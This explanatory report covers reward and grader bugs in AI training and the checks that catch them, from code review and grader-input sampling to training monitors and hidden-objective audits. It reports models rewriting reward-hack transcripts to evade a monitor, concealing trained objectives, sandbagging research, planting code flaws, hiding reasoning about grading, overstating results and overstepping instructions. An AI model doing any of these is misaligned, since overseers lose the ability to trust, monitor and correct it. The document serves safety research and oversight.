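A hypothetical example shows how much that loss could matter. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal, and an 80% chance that a model with such a goal would mention it somewhere in the transcripts they read. If they read the transcripts and find no mention, the probability of a dangerous goal falls to about 2%. But if training has reduced the chance of a mention from 80% to 20%, the same result should lower the probability only to about 8%, and developers who do not know about the bug will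 still estimate 2%.

### Other pressures on the reasoning

Other parts of training may threaten monitorability more than accidental grading does. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood Research warns that this can pass on reasoning habits. Redwood also cites evidence that ordinary training on answers can affect the reasoning. Because either effect could be larger than that of a small share of accidental grading, Redwood thinks companies and activists would be mistaken to concentrate too much on this one error.

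According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview likewise learned early in training from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If the newest models are reticent about such content in their reasoning, part of the cause could be an old training method that worked as its designers intended.

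Other factors can also make reasoning harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. It also reports that the model often reasons about being graded, and does not always put this into words. If a model came to believe that graders could read its reasoning, it might adjust what it wrote even in episodes where they could not. Nobody has shown that this happened in the affected runs, but experiments on o3 make it plausible, because o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed graders rewarded.

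Redwood researchers were more worried by what the errors showed about the companies' procedures than by their effects on current models. In an assessment of Anthropic's errors, they wrote that similar problems "could be fatal" once models are more dangerous. They expect such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems, which tend to focus on whatever someone might check. They argue that if a company can't be confident that training went as planned, its safety assessments can't be trusted, even when it reports its mistakes openly. Redwood's later review of OpenAI quotes this assessment and agrees with it, although Redwood thinks OpenAI's new detection system may reliably prevent this particular error from recurring.

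## How well current checks find such bugs

Developers can catch a bug by reviewing the code, inspecting what the graders receive, monitoring the run, or testing the finished model. The early checks can expose the fault itself, so in principle they can find a bug with any of the four results, including no effect. The later checks can reveal a bug only through the consequences they measure.

### Reviewing code and environments

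At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. This review covers most of the nontrivial code that directly builds its models, but only some research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects.

Looking for such mismatches is, almost by definition, looking for bugs. OpenAI's reversed reward came from a change meant only to reorganize code, which should have left every reward the same. An automatic test that scored the same outputs before and after the change would have caught the error, without anyone having to predict what the model might learn from it.

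Code review works less well when nobody has stated what the code is meant to do. Graders could also see the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. A reviewer at the time would have had no rule to check the code against.

Once a rule exists, a program can enforce it. Anthropic already runs automatic tests of security rules, such as a ban on network traffic between two particular machines. A similar test for rewards could put a unique string in the reasoning of an artificial episode and fail if the string appeared in the grader's input.

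Anthropic also checks its training environments before a run for possible reward hacks and for tasks where the rewarded behavior differs from what the prompt specifies. It found and fixed many faults this way before training Mythos Preview. It has not measured how effective this process is, and it knows that some faulty environments got through, because the model behaved in concerning ways during training.

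Two teams could estimate how many faults remain in a set of environments by checking them independently and comparing their lists. The number of faults found is not enough on its own. Suppose one team finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.

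In a separate check, Anthropic looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. It asked whether each one rewarded pursuing goals far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model earn reward. No environment scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. This check looks directly for objective shift, but only for one kind, power-seeking.

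Some mistakes may still have affected the model's behaviour. In early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and took excessive measures to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic thinks one important cause was that training covered too few situations of this kind. It says that errors in how environments were built may also have contributed, but does not say how much.

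### Reading what graders receive

In their assessment of Anthropic's errors, Redwood researchers proposed a simple check: someone reads 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random examples include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the error that affected 8% of episodes, 0.92¹⁰⁰ is about 0.0002, so the chance is over 99.9%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

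| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the reader recognizes the error. Redwood's researchers state the same condition, since someone who didn't know that graders should never see the reasoning might not notice anything wrong. If a reader noticed only one affected example in ten, the error affecting 8% of examples would be as hard to find as one affecting 0.8%, and reading 100 examples would reveal it only 55% of the time.

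Rare faults are easier to find if they are concentrated in one kind of task, as Anthropic's smaller error was. If a run has 1,000 kinds of task, a reviewer can read two episodes of each by reading 2,000 in total, and a fault that affects every episode of one kind is certain to appear, however rare that kind is. Redwood's researchers also suggest extra checks on the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end.

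Outside researchers guess that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before it reached Mythos Preview. They think one person might have needed a couple of weeks to build a process that caught most such faults before training. They call both estimates speculation.

Reading grader inputs can also reveal missing information. In the misleading-humans study, reading a single example would have shown that the reward model was scoring arguments about a story it had not been given. But this check misses bugs where the grader receives the right text and then gives it the wrong reward, because the input looks normal.

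Redwood's researchers also proposed a test that a program can run on many episodes. The program takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score it again. If the reward changes, the grader is using the reasoning.

Language-model graders sometimes give the same text different scores, so the program must first measure this variation. Suppose repeated scores of one episode have a standard deviation of 0.1, and changing the reasoning lowers the average reward by 0.01. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the program needs about 800 pairs of scores for the 0.01 drop to be twice its standard error.

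Random changes could miss a grader that reacts only to something rare, such as an admission of a power-seeking goal. A developer could insert that admission into the reasoning of ordinary episodes and see whether the rewards fall. This would test the grader's reaction directly, even if the model rarely wrote one on its own.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output for an input but people know how the output should change when the input changes. For example, replacing a right answer with a wrong one should lower the reward, so the same kind of program would also expose a reversed sign.

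### Monitoring episodes during training

During training, Anthropic uses AI monitors to read episodes and flag bad behaviour. To test these monitors, it ran a key component of the system on a set of realistic reward hacks and on several datasets that other researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. The component reliably detected all the datasets. It also detected about 90% of the types of hack often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe problems. The share of individual cheating episodes that the monitor flags may be different.

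Most of the hacks the monitor missed could be mistaken for ordinary work. In one, the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor attributed this to inefficiency. The monitor also had trouble with models that did only the graded part of a task or looked for easy points. It ignored another hack because an inoculation prompt had permitted the behavior.

A bug could easily produce behaviour of this kind. If a grader mistakenly checks only the first of two files, the model may learn to leave the second unfinished, and a monitor may detect only incomplete work. The test also used hacks that Anthropic already knew about, so the detection rate for unfamiliar hacks could be lower.

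Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detectable hacks to make them less obvious. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

The company considers the 50-edit version unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. But it has trained them on their reasoning by accident, and it could train them against the monitor by accident too. If a bug passed the monitor's verdicts to the reward code, training would push the model toward hacks that the monitor misses. The number of flags would fall, which could look like better behaviour.

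Monitoring is therefore best at finding objective shifts that lead to visibly bad actions. It is poorly suited to detecting capability loss, since a model that fails because of a wrong discount factor makes the same ordinary mistakes as any weak model. It also can't show whether the trainer received the reward that the environment sent, though a step ledger can. Anthropic logs every reinforcement learning episode, so if a bug is discovered later, the company can search the logs for its effects, much as OpenAI did when it scanned past runs.

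### Auditing the finished model

In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.

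The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors described in a prompt. It had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, which is a plausible result of training on a faulty reward. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, though one agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The table shows the total hours each team's members worked before making the key discovery.

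| Access | Found the objective? | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| Prompts and answers only | No | More than 70 |

The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one set of training text. Someone reading that text at random would have needed about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing one, but the teams had better ways to search. The fastest solution came from a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and followed one of them to the documents.

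The team without sparse autoencoders wrote the opening of a supposedly private note and let the model continue it. The continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team search terms. The team had already found the documents by luck, after searching for an invented person's name that appeared in them.

The team that took 31 hours benefited from a real bug. The researchers had meant to remove all hidden reasoning from the training examples, but their code left it in 44 of about 70,000. The team noticed the markers around the leftover reasoning and used them in prompts that revealed more of the model's strange behaviour.

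Marks and colleagues warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because documents in the data stated the key facts outright. A bug in a grader would leave only episodes and rewards, with no text explaining the mistake. The game may also have been too hard in one respect, since few bugs would train a model to conceal its objective. There were only four teams, and they differed in size, so the hours each team took are weak evidence of which method works best. The fourth team's failure is still discouraging for outside researchers, who rarely get access to a company's training data.

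Anthropic has since run similar exercises with other models. An automated auditor identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given an older Claude model through its instructions. In one of the three failures, the model was quietly doing poor research on purpose. An auditor can easily mistake such a change in objective for a loss of capability.

In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a misaligned model. Researchers had trained the model to put bugs and flaws into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors never created that situation. Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitor flagged the data that had taught the model this behaviour.

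### How much a clean audit proves

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no undiscovered tendencies that would make it riskier. A Redwood Research post points out that this conclusion depends on the assessment being reliable enough that it would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued bad goals.

Bugs are one reason that audit results can improve more than the model does. In their assessment of Anthropic's errors, Redwood's researchers argue that there are many ways for developers to train accidentally on something they meant to keep for testing. If training includes examples made in the same way as the tests, the model may learn to recognize a test. If developers remove only the reward hacks they notice, the model may learn the others.

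Anthropic gives two main reasons for its confidence. First, a model with bad goals would have had to hide them throughout the assessment, and Mythos Preview does not keep secrets reliably enough to do that. Second, the assessment might never have triggered the bad behaviour, but Anthropic considers this less likely because much of its evidence comes from real work inside the company, which probably included opportunities to do harm.

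The company also uses canary strings to keep its tests out of training. These are unique markers in public test files that let a filter recognize and remove the files. A bug in that filter could let the tests into training without lowering any score, but it would not affect the evidence from real work.

When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models, they did not find that small changes to the company's normal training process readily led to consistent or subtle misalignment. Many bugs are small changes of this kind, so the result is evidence against the idea that any mistake could give a model hidden goals. However, the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this greatly limits its confidence that the finding still holds.

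Anthropic also points out that earlier models it trained in similar ways have not shown dangerous goals after release. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and says that Anthropic admits this. A new, undetected bug would weaken the argument further, because the training process would no longer be similar.

Other evaluators report similar results and reservations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no research sabotage in tests of three earlier Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests that included Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. It was more concerned about tests in which a model had to continue work that already contained the start of a sabotage attempt.

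The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's evaluations, and he takes the missed model as confirmation. He is still confident that Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview. Redwood Research also says current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the same kind of audit would be good enough for a more dangerous model.

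### AI-written and AI-reviewed code

Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding, often on tasks that take hours or days. Its staff know some of the model's common mistakes, which include insecure code, overstated research results, and oversight damage in the form of simple errors that make a safety method look less promising than it is.

The company says it does not rely on Claude for any critical part of its research without human review and other checks. That protection will weaken if the code grows faster than the time people have to read it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that work sloppily, oversell their results, and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The author based this mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and acknowledges using them in ways that probably make such problems more common or more visible.

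Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if none were trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that much of this research is hard to supervise.

AI systems can also read code that people would never get to. After reading the review of the misleading-humans study, one person asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code and reported that it found the truncated inputs. The human reviewers had searched the code closely only after noticing the repeated answer letter. The review was already public, so Claude may have learned about the bug in training. Claude also listed a few possible bugs in the PPO code, which the reader had not checked.

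Unchecked suggestions like these take time to sort through. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 code changes contain a serious reward bug, and that an AI reviewer flags nine of them along with 2% of the other changes. Developers then have about 209 flagged changes to examine, and only about one in 23 contains such a bug. This is far less work than reading all 10,000, but it helps only if people still take the flags seriously after dozens of false alarms.

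Long inputs may be another weakness. In a test by Anthropic, one of its AI monitors flagged 87% of 20 hard examples of bad behaviour by AI agents. The rate fell to 63% when the company put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each example, and to 32% when it added another 200,000 tokens after it. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real system, which checks a long transcript many times along the way. The examples were transcripts, not training code, but a serious bug can also be a single line in a very large amount of harmless text.

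An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, especially if the two are related models. Developers could measure this by planting known bugs, such as a reversed sign or a missing input, in code from several models and counting how many each reviewer finds.
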